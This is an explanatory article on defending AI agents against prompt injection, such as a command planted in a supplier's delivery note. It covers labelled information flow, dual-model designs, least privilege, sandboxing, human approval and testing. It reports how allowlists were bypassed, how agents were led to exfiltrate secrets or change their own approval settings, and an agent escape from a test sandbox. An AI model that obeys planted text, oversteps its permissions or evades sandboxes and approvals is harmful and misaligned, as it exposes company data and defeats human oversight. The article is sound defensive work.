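A form does not stop a supplier from lying about the number of valves, and it can't carry information that its designers did not foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the second limitation for a coding agent that sees outside software only as a strictly formatted list of functions. They call this the safest design they can consider for such an agent, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that a programmer would read. They analyzed ten applications on paper and did not test the designs with attackers.

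### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control allows free text but tracks where it came from and what it has influenced, much like the content map that Surapani and colleagues propose. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding it to access control, which only determines whether an agent may use a resource.

With a delivery note, it works like this:

1. The summarising agent's harness labels each piece of content when it arrives. The purchasing manager's request is trusted and the delivery note is untrusted.
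2. The model reads both and writes a report. The harness can't tell which words came from which source, so it labels the whole report untrusted.
3. The harness sends the label in a separate field that the model can't edit, and signs it with the report.
4. When the audit agent's model reads the report, its harness labels the model's context untrusted, along with every tool call that the model then proposes.
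5. The harness allows only trusted tool calls to use the command line, so it refuses the stranger's command.

If $T$ means trusted, $U$ means untrusted and $\sqcup$ combines two labels, the rule in the second step is

$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad U\sqcup U=U$$

Another kind of label protects secrets by listing who may read something. Suppose that the purchasing and legal departments may read the contracts, while purchasing and the warehouse may read the delivery log. Only purchasing may read a text based on both:

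$$\{\text{purchasing, legal}\}\cap\{\text{purchasing, warehouse}\}=\{\text{purchasing}\}$$

The harness then blocks that text from being sent to anyone else. This works only if the harness can determine where a tool sends its data, which is easy for an email tool but hard for an unrestricted command line.

Unlike a classifier, the harness does not have to recognise the attack, so rewording the delivery note does not help the stranger. But the label also blocks legitimate work, because once the audit agent's model has read the report, it can no longer use the command line even to search the warehouse log.

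One remedy is to let a person approve an action that depends on untrusted text, though AI Now's doubts about human approval apply here too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests that authenticated provenance could justify a less restrictive label, for example when a known maintainer has signed a code change. The audit agent could then trust a signed message written by the purchasing manager more than a signed summary of strangers' documents.

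### Two models, only one of which reads the report

The harness can keep the report out of the audit agent's context so that it doesn't have to label that context untrusted. In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in variables, and the privileged model sees only the variables' names. When the privileged model uses a variable in a tool call, ordinary code inserts the contents. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), both CaMeL and FIDES implement this pattern.

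In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program. In the purchasing department, the program might fetch the report, have a quarantined model extract the number of valves, count the deliveries and email the result to the purchasing manager. A planted instruction could change the extracted number or the wording of the email, but it could not add a step or choose another recipient.

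CaMeL uses one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. All six are meant to keep untrusted text from triggering a consequential action after a model has read it. The table applies them to the purchasing department.

| Pattern | How the audit would work | What a stranger's text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the manager's request into one of several fixed checks and never reads the results | Nothing through the model, which reads no outside text |
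| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads the report | Change the values used in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a number or a yes-or-no answer | Give a false answer about its own document |
| Dual model | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model reads the report | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that handles the report | Falsify the data that passes through the program |
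| Context minimisation | The harness removes the report from the context once the model has chosen a check | Influence the choice of check |

A fixed plan gives little protection if the tools in it are powerful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent commits in advance to using only two commands, one to search for files and one to move them. A planted instruction could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. An audit agent whose plan includes the step "run a command" would be even more exposed.

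### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft combined labels with the dual-model pattern in a system called FIDES. FIDES stores a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would make the context less trusted, so the planning model can still read trusted results directly. The planning model can also query a quarantined model and specify the type of answer.

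Suppose the manager wants a count of deliveries only if the report mentions a shortage. The planning model has the quarantined model check the report for one, and accepts only yes or no as the answer. The answer is still untrusted, but a company may decide that one bit is safe to act on. The stranger could cause or prevent a count by falsifying the answer, but could not introduce a new command.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted instructions. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent, each using GPT-4o and run with and without the rules that check labels. The first column of figures shows the number of successful attacks, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. The other columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

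| System | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with rules | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rules stopped every attack, even with the basic agent, so the main benefit of FIDES was that it completed more tasks under them. Averaged over the four settings, it completed about 50% of the tasks, compared with 42% for the basic agent with rules, which is the 8% gain that the paper reports. But the basic agent completed about 84% without protection, so task completion would fall by about 34 percentage points at a company that adopted FIDES with GPT-4o.

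The paper's introduction reports a much smaller loss of 6.3% from hiding and revealing information when the rules are off. The table shows a drop of about 24 points for GPT-4o, so the smaller number may come from a different model. Better models seem to reduce the loss. FIDES with rules completed 68% of the travel tasks using OpenAI's o1, up from 41% using GPT-4o.

The zeros depend on correct labels. The researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to label its fields without knowing where attacks will come from. If it wrongly labelled the suppliers' ticket system as trusted, a command planted in a ticket would pass the check.

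The rules should block some of the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the audit agent should not do with a delivery note.

Even with correct labels, FIDES does not stop a planted instruction that alters text but leaves the agent's actions unchanged. For example, a supplier's email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the agent would deliver it. FIDES also does not prevent implicit flows, in which an outsider learns a secret by observing which actions the agent takes.

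*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports weaker results for FIDES, which caught 17 of 40 implicit flows and 5 of 30 flows that crossed from one session or agent to another. It also flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases. The poor result on implicit flows is unsurprising because FIDES was not designed to stop them. The paper presents a rival system, NeuroTaint, which did far better on the same cases, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

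### Carrying labels from one agent to the next

A label on the delivery note can't help the audit agent if the summarising agent leaves the label out of its report. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL protected each agent separately, but a planted instruction still added a step to the last agent's plan.

Trail of Bits proposes attaching a record of its source to each input and extending that record as the input moves between agents. For the stranger's command, the record would read "outside document, summarising agent, audit agent". Code would check this record before running anything, and could block anything that came from an outside document from reaching the command line.

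Trail of Bits argues that such checks belong in the code that connects the agents, not in any one agent. In one supporting demonstration, a web-reading agent uses a language model to screen the pages it visits, but the attacker puts the instruction in the web address, which the agent never screens. Trail of Bits does not report a test of the proposed record.

In *SafeFlow*, Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested labels that cross several handoffs. Two of their system's seven labels mark sensitive sources such as passwords, four mark risky actions such as running code, and one marks input that can steer the agents' planning. The system copies the labels whenever an agent delegates, rewrites or summarises something. It holds back each irreversible action until it has examined the whole chain of events, then allows the action only if the task needs it and its target is authorised.

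Across four benchmarks, SafeFlow reduced the success rate of attacks from 69.3% to 12.7%. The rate was 22.8% when only three of the seven labels were passed on at handoffs, so a good part of the protection came from passing the labels on. On the only benchmark about prompt injection, the rate fell from 71.8% to 11.8%. The system completed about 91% of harmless tasks, compared with 95% without a defence, and added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful task.

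SafeFlow offers no guarantee like the one FIDES gives for correctly labelled data, because a language model assigns some of its labels. Code applies the rules, but it can't act on a label the model failed to assign. When attackers tried to hide the evidence or spread it over more agents, their success rate rose to 22.7% on average. Adaptive attackers succeeded far more often against the classifiers, although the two studies used different attacks and tasks.

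Other designs try to make labels less restrictive. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent that reads untrusted text may keep its tools, because the labels restrict what it can do with them afterwards. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent create a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted text. The copy can return its findings only in a fixed format, and the original agent continues from where it was. An audit agent could use such a copy to read a delivery note without giving up its command line.

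### One planted command in three handoffs

Suppose the stranger's delivery note completely fools the summarising agent's model, and the model tries to pass the command on. The table shows what happens to the command in a free-text report, in the three-field form, and in a labelled report with the dual-model pattern.

| Stage | Free text | Form | Labelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summarising agent sends | A summary that recommends the command | "Delivered quantity, file 2207, 400" | A summary that recommends the command, labelled untrusted |
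| The signature is | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| The audit agent's planning model sees | The whole summary | The result of the check | The name of a variable that contains the summary |
| What happens next | The model may call the command line with the stranger's command | Code counts the valves in the warehouse log | A quarantined model extracts the quantity, and the planning model requests the same count |
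| If the planning model proposes the command anyway | The harness runs it | Not possible: only code chooses commands | The harness refuses, because the model must have opened the untrusted summary |
| What the stranger can still achieve | Anything the audit agent's permissions allow | A false quantity | A false quantity, or a misleading summary for a person who reads it |

The safer handoffs can leave out information the audit agent needs. Suppose an honest supplier delivers 380 valves to the usual warehouse and 20 to another site under a different order number, and explains this in the delivery note. With free text, the audit agent can read the explanation and search for the other order. But the form has no field for a second order number, so an audit that relies on it reports 20 missing valves.

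With labelled text, the quarantined model can extract the second order number, and the harness can compare it with the company's list of orders before running another count. This works because somebody has already written a check that takes an order number. If checking the supplier's explanation requires a new kind of search, the planning model would have to read the note to write the command, and the harness would not run that command without a person's approval.

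## If the audit agent must run commands, how can the damage be contained?

The safest handoffs prevent a supplier's words from influencing which commands run, but the company may still want its audit agent to write searches that nobody planned. Suppose the company lets the agent use the command line, every check has failed to stop a malicious message, and the model has just proposed a tool call that would copy the supplier contracts to a stranger's machine.

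Once the agent tries to run a command, the possible damage depends on whose authority the command uses, which programs and arguments the harness accepts, where the command runs, what it can reach from there, and who has to approve it. These depend on ordinary code and on how the company has set up its computers.

### Whose authority the command uses

Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its job requires. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance gives an invented example of what happens without it. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal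 because a trusted agent carried out every action.

Least privilege would reduce this damage, but it doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If the audit agent's job includes checking agreed prices, it needs to read the contracts, and so a stranger who can steer it can also make it read them. A stricter rule is that an action should carry no more authority than the least trusted party who shaped it. If $P$ is the set of things a party may do, then

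$$P_{\text{action}}=P_{\text{agent}}\cap P_{\text{requester}}\cap P_{\text{author}}$$

with one more set for every other party whose text influenced the action. In the purchasing department, the sets might look like this:

| Right | Audit agent | Purchasing manager | Author of an outside document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the deliveries for an order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the contracts | Yes | Yes | No |
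| Send files outside the company | Yes | Yes | No |

A command shaped only by the manager's request has all three rights. Once the delivery note has influenced it, the intersection is empty and the harness blocks the copying of the contracts. The rule would also have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the compiler would have lost its right to write to it whenever a customer chose the file name.

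But the rule also blocks ordinary work. A supplier has no right to search the company's warehouse log, so the harness would block a count of the valves if the delivery note had prompted it. Applied strictly, the rule would even have stopped Tymshare's compiler from recording its usage statistics, because those depended on the customer's program.

The company can fix this by deciding which actions outside documents may trigger. It might let any document trigger a count of an order's deliveries, because a count changes nothing and the result goes only to the manager. The intersection then contains that one right. Someone has to make each exception, and a careless one, such as permission to search any record, would give much of the agent's authority back to the stranger.

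The harness can use the labels on untrusted text to identify who influenced an action, and it should treat unlabeled text as if a stranger wrote it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, recommends something similar. An agent that delegates work should pass on narrower permissions than its own, and the system should check authority again at every privileged action, especially after a handoff, a delay or a retry. To stop the delivery note, the check must establish that the manager actually ordered the action. The manager is allowed to read contracts and send files, so the stranger's command would pass a check of the manager's permissions alone.

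Permissions like these require the audit agent to have its own identity. If it used the manager's login, the company's other systems would treat its requests as the manager's. *Risks and Controls* advises against letting agents use the credentials of the people they serve. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own keys and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them. It also warns against checking permissions only once, at startup, because an attacker can exploit a decision that is no longer valid.

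### Why a list of approved programs is not enough

Many harnesses run a command without asking anyone if the program is on an approved list. In google/adk-python, such a list failed because git can start other programs. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, an article from October 2025, reports similar failures in three popular agents that it does not name. (RCE, or remote code execution, means running code on someone else's computer.)

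One agent could run a project's tests without approval. The testing program has an option to run the tests through another program, so a command that began with an approved name could start an unapproved program.

Another agent had a shorter list, blocked the best-known options of this kind, and asked a person before creating files. The testers studied its filters for gaps and found unchecked options in two approved programs that don't look dangerous on a list. One program could write text of the attacker's choice to a file, and the other could run that file.

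The third agent had a safer design, in which the model supplied only a search term and the harness built the command. But the harness didn't mark the term as data, so the command treated a term that looked like an option as an option. Many programs accept a marker meaning that everything after it is plain text, and adding this marker would have prevented the problem.

Trail of Bits considers sandboxing the most effective defence. It ranks harness code that builds and checks each command second, and lists of safe commands a distant third. Filtering out every dangerous command option is impractical because common programs have hundreds of options between them, and some of the dangerous ones have legitimate uses.

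Code that checks commands can also contain mistakes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents and found 15 security issues. In five agents, they could run any command on the user's computer without the user's approval. In four, they could steal files from anywhere on it. The causes included these:

- One agent searched the whole command for an approved name. It therefore accepted a harmful command that mentioned an approved program in a comment.
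- Four agents overlooked some of the characters, such as line breaks, that allow one command to contain another.
- One agent let its model fill in the field that said whether a person had to approve the command. Planted text could tell the model to answer "no".
- One agent kept its approval setting in a project file that it could edit freely. A planted instruction could switch approval off and then run a command.

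The paper does not name the agents or give version numbers, so outsiders cannot check which are still vulnerable. The vendors fixed two of the issues and gave them numbers in the public catalogue of software flaws. They said some of the other behaviour the researchers reported was intended.

A useful list of what the audit agent may run would contain complete operations instead of programs. One entry might be "count the deliveries for an order", where the order number has to match one on the company's own list.

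### Running commands where there is nothing to steal

The audit agent sometimes needs to run new searches that a list of fixed operations doesn't include. A sandbox can allow them because it limits what a command can affect, so nobody has to judge the command.

For each audit, the harness could start a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), copy in the delivery log and the order list, give it no network connection or credentials, and delete it at the end. The stranger's command would then fail however the delivery note was worded, both because the machine contains no contracts and because it has no way to send anything out.

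Commands in this sandbox have so little authority that the company can reasonably let an outside document influence them. The audit agent's model can therefore read the honest supplier's explanation and write a search for the 20 missing valves, which the stricter handoffs did not allow.

Output from the sandbox can still mislead the audit agent. A hostile command could print "400 delivered" whatever the log contains, so the harness should treat the output as untrusted. The audit agent can use it as a lead, for example to find a second order number, and then confirm the figure with a fixed check outside the sandbox.

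The output can also leak data when another program displays it. One agent that Lee and colleagues tested could draw diagrams containing images from the web. A planted instruction made it put a secret into an image's address, so drawing the diagram sent the secret to whoever controlled that address. The company should display audit findings as plain text and not forward them to suppliers automatically.

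In a sandbox, the audit agent can search only the records that the harness copied in, so it will find nothing if the harness copied the log from one warehouse and the 20 valves went to another. Cutting off the network suits this audit because the harness can copy the data in advance, but an agent that must consult live outside services would need a list of permitted addresses. Sandboxes can also have flaws that let agents out, as happened when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

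### What isolation current agents have

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, which ran the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, and three similar open-source assistants. IronClaw is a version designed for security, Nanobot is deliberately small, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container that restricts what it can do.

The researchers compared the model in such an agent to an untrusted user of a shared computer. An operating system protects its files and other users no matter what that user does, and they argue that a harness should do the same when an attacker has manipulated the model. They tried 16 attacks, delivered through either a malicious add-on or messages from someone permitted to talk to the agent. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in up to three attempts. Some attacks did not apply to agents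 that lacked the relevant feature.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Successful attacks on the sandbox | Could an attacker alter the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 of 16 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| NemoClaw | 11 of 16 | 1 of 5 | Yes |
| Nanobot | 7 of 15 | 0 of 5 | No |
| IronClaw | 7 of 12 | 1 of 5 | Yes |

Sandboxing made a large difference. OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default and failed every test in that group. Nanobot passed them all, but only after the researchers switched on its sandbox, which is off by default. Small gaps let one attack change IronClaw's configuration and another extract NemoClaw's hidden instructions.

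None of the four agents kept its tasks separate. Each tool's output stayed in the context that the model used for the next tool, and in all four agents one user could extract data from another user's conversation. If an audit agent built this way worked through several hundred suppliers, a line in one supplier's delivery note might make it reveal another supplier's prices. Starting each audit with an empty context as well as a new sandbox would prevent this.

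These results apply to four fast-changing programs run with their recommended settings. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because those usually run in more tightly controlled environments. Most of the tests used one open-weight model. When the researchers repeated them on IronClaw with Gemini-2.5 and GPT-5.5, most of the attacks still worked, some after rewording.

### Approvals that no agent can give

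Some actions, such as deleting an invoice or changing an order, have lasting effects that a sandbox can't contain. The Australian Signals Directorate says that a person should approve high-impact actions before they happen, and that designers or operators should decide which actions these are. The agent should have no influence over that decision. Two of the coding agents in *Takedown* broke that rule. One let its model decide whether to ask for approval, and the other could change its own approval setting.

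Under the guidance, several agents together can approve an action with moderate stakes, but a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. This may give the agents' agreement too much weight. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models which found that, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two audit agents that read the same report also read any command planted in it. If authority depends on who shaped an action, the second agent's approval adds none, because the stranger who planted the command shaped both agents' decisions. A second agent can still be useful if the company lets it block actions but never authorise them.

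The harness could require an approval that no agent can supply. It would send the request to a page that the agents have no login for. The page would show the purchasing manager the exact command, the records it would change and the documents that influenced it. The manager would approve the command with a physical security key. The harness would accept the approval once, within a few minutes, and only for that command.

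The page should show the command itself as well as the agent's description, because the description can make a stranger's request look like routine work.

A large audit could also produce more requests than anyone would read carefully. If it covers 500 documents and each needs three commands, asking about every command would produce 1,500 requests, or 25 hours of work at one minute each. *Risks and Controls* describes the likely result. Reviewers start to trust the system too much, approve by reflex and eventually lose the knowledge they need to spot a mistake. It suggests several remedies:

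- Set a maximum number of requests per reviewer, and pause less important agents when requests exceed it.
- Let ordinary code approve low-risk actions that someone can easily undo.
- Mix in requests that are known to be bad, and measure how many the reviewers catch.
- Give reviewers the power to stop an agent or reverse what it has done.

Neither government document says how many requests a person can review well, and Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue without measuring it, so the company will have to find its own limit. In the purchasing department, the sandbox avoids most of these requests, because the agent can search inside it without approval and needs approval only to change the company's records.

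### Logs that agents cannot write

In the original attack, the log recorded an authorised agent using an authorised tool. This was accurate but of little use to an investigator. A better log would also show the report that came before the command, where the report's text originated, and which rule allowed the command to run. *Risks and Controls* recommends recording each agent's actions, handoffs and intermediate outputs, with a separate identity for every running copy. It also suggests logging how the receiving agent interpreted a message, because that helps show where an invented claim first appeared.

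An agent that can edit its log can remove evidence of what it did. In another invented example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has permission to write almost anywhere. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. Three of the four assistants in the table above would not have met the first recommendation.

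The audit agent's harness should write its log to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. The log will contain suppliers' prices and much other confidential information, so the company also has to restrict who can read it.

A log of sandbox activity can trigger an alarm, though it can't stop an attack. Searching the warehouse log never requires the network, so even one attempt to connect from inside the sandbox is a good reason to alert someone immediately.

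### The purchasing department, redesigned

The two government documents differ in their approach to whether a company should build such a system at all. The Australian Signals Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and extending their access in stages. An agent with an open command line and access to every contract doesn't fit that description, though one that searches a copy of the delivery log comes much closer. *Risks and Controls* describes a range of controls and leaves the choice to the company, because preventing a harmless failure does not justify the same expense as preventing a dangerous one.

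It also warns companies not to assume that they govern every agent in their systems. If a supplier uses an agent to write its delivery notes, the purchasing department is exchanging messages with an agent it can't configure, inspect or switch off.

With that in mind, the company could change its system like this:

| Control | New arrangement | What happens to the stranger's command |
|---|---|---|
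| Authority | The audit agent has its own identity, valid for one audit. Outside documents may cause delivery counts and sandboxed searches, and nothing else | The harness refuses to run it outside the sandbox |
| Programs and arguments | Outside the sandbox, only fixed checks run, with order numbers from the company's list | It is not one of the checks |
| Location | Every other command runs in a fresh virtual machine with limits on time and storage | It runs there |
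| Reach | The machine has copies of the delivery log and order list, but no contracts, credentials or network | It finds nothing to copy and no way to send it |
| Approval | The manager approves every change to the company's records, on a page that agents cannot use | It changes no company records, so the manager receives no request |
| Log | The harness records everything on a separate machine | The failed connection sets off an alarm |

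The audit agent no longer checks prices, because it has lost access to the contracts. If the company wants those checks, it can add another fixed operation that looks up one price for one order and returns a number.

The honest supplier does better than before. The audit agent reads in the note that 20 valves went to another site, writes a search and finds them under a second order number. The harness confirms that the number is on the company's list and runs the ordinary count on that order. The manager receives a finding of 400 valves in two deliveries and doesn't have to approve anything.

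A hostile note can still waste computing time in the sandbox or spoil one audit, and a false count will go unnoticed if the warehouse log contains the same error.

### Testing the new system

The company should test the whole system, because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. It should also monitor the computers directly rather than rely on the agents' reports. Pirch and colleagues monitored file and network activity from the operating system's core to catch harmful actions even if the agent later undid them. They restored the machine to the same saved state before each run so one test could not affect the next.

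| Test | What the testers send | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Planted command | Delivery notes with a command that tries to contact a test server belonging to the company | The test server receives nothing |
| Planted command, without the model | The same command sent straight to the harness as a tool call | The test server receives nothing |
| Forged sender | Reports with no signature, the wrong key, an expired key or an altered figure | The report never reaches the model |
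| Replayed message | Genuine reports sent again, before and after they expire | The report never reaches the model |
| Harmless tasks | Honest notes, including split deliveries and provisional counts | The finding is correct, and no one has to approve a search |

The test without the model is important because if the model refuses every planted command, the testers can't tell whether the sandbox would have contained the damage had it agreed.

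Suppose 300 planted commands produce no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

So 300 clean trials give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the bound falls:

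| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. The same formula shows that a few trials prove little. An attack that fails three times in a row, as the unsuccessful ones did in the tests of the four assistants, could still have a success rate of up to 63% if each attempt were a matter of chance. Three failures are stronger evidence when a fixed rule blocks the attack every time.

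The company needs 300 trials for each kind of attack that depends on the model's behaviour. The trials should use different delivery notes, because running one note 300 times measures only how the system handles that note. Repetition adds even less for forged and replayed messages, because ordinary code checks them and will normally give the same answer each time. For those messages, the testers should cover as many kinds of forgery as they can think of.

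The bound holds only if future delivery notes resemble the ones in the test, and an attacker can choose notes that do not. The testers at Trail of Bits examined the filters, found what was missing and kept adjusting their prompt until it worked. Published defences that had stopped nearly every attack from a fixed list failed most of the time against attackers who adapted in this way.

Even an attacker who learns nothing can keep trying. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance that at least one of 300 poisoned delivery notes succeeds is

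$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95$$

The company should also pay skilled people to attack the system, show them how it works and let them adapt their attacks. They should focus on the parts that depend on judgement or complicated code, such as the model, the approval page and the sandbox software. If a contract isn't in the sandbox, no wording can make the sandbox send it, so they don't need to test for that.
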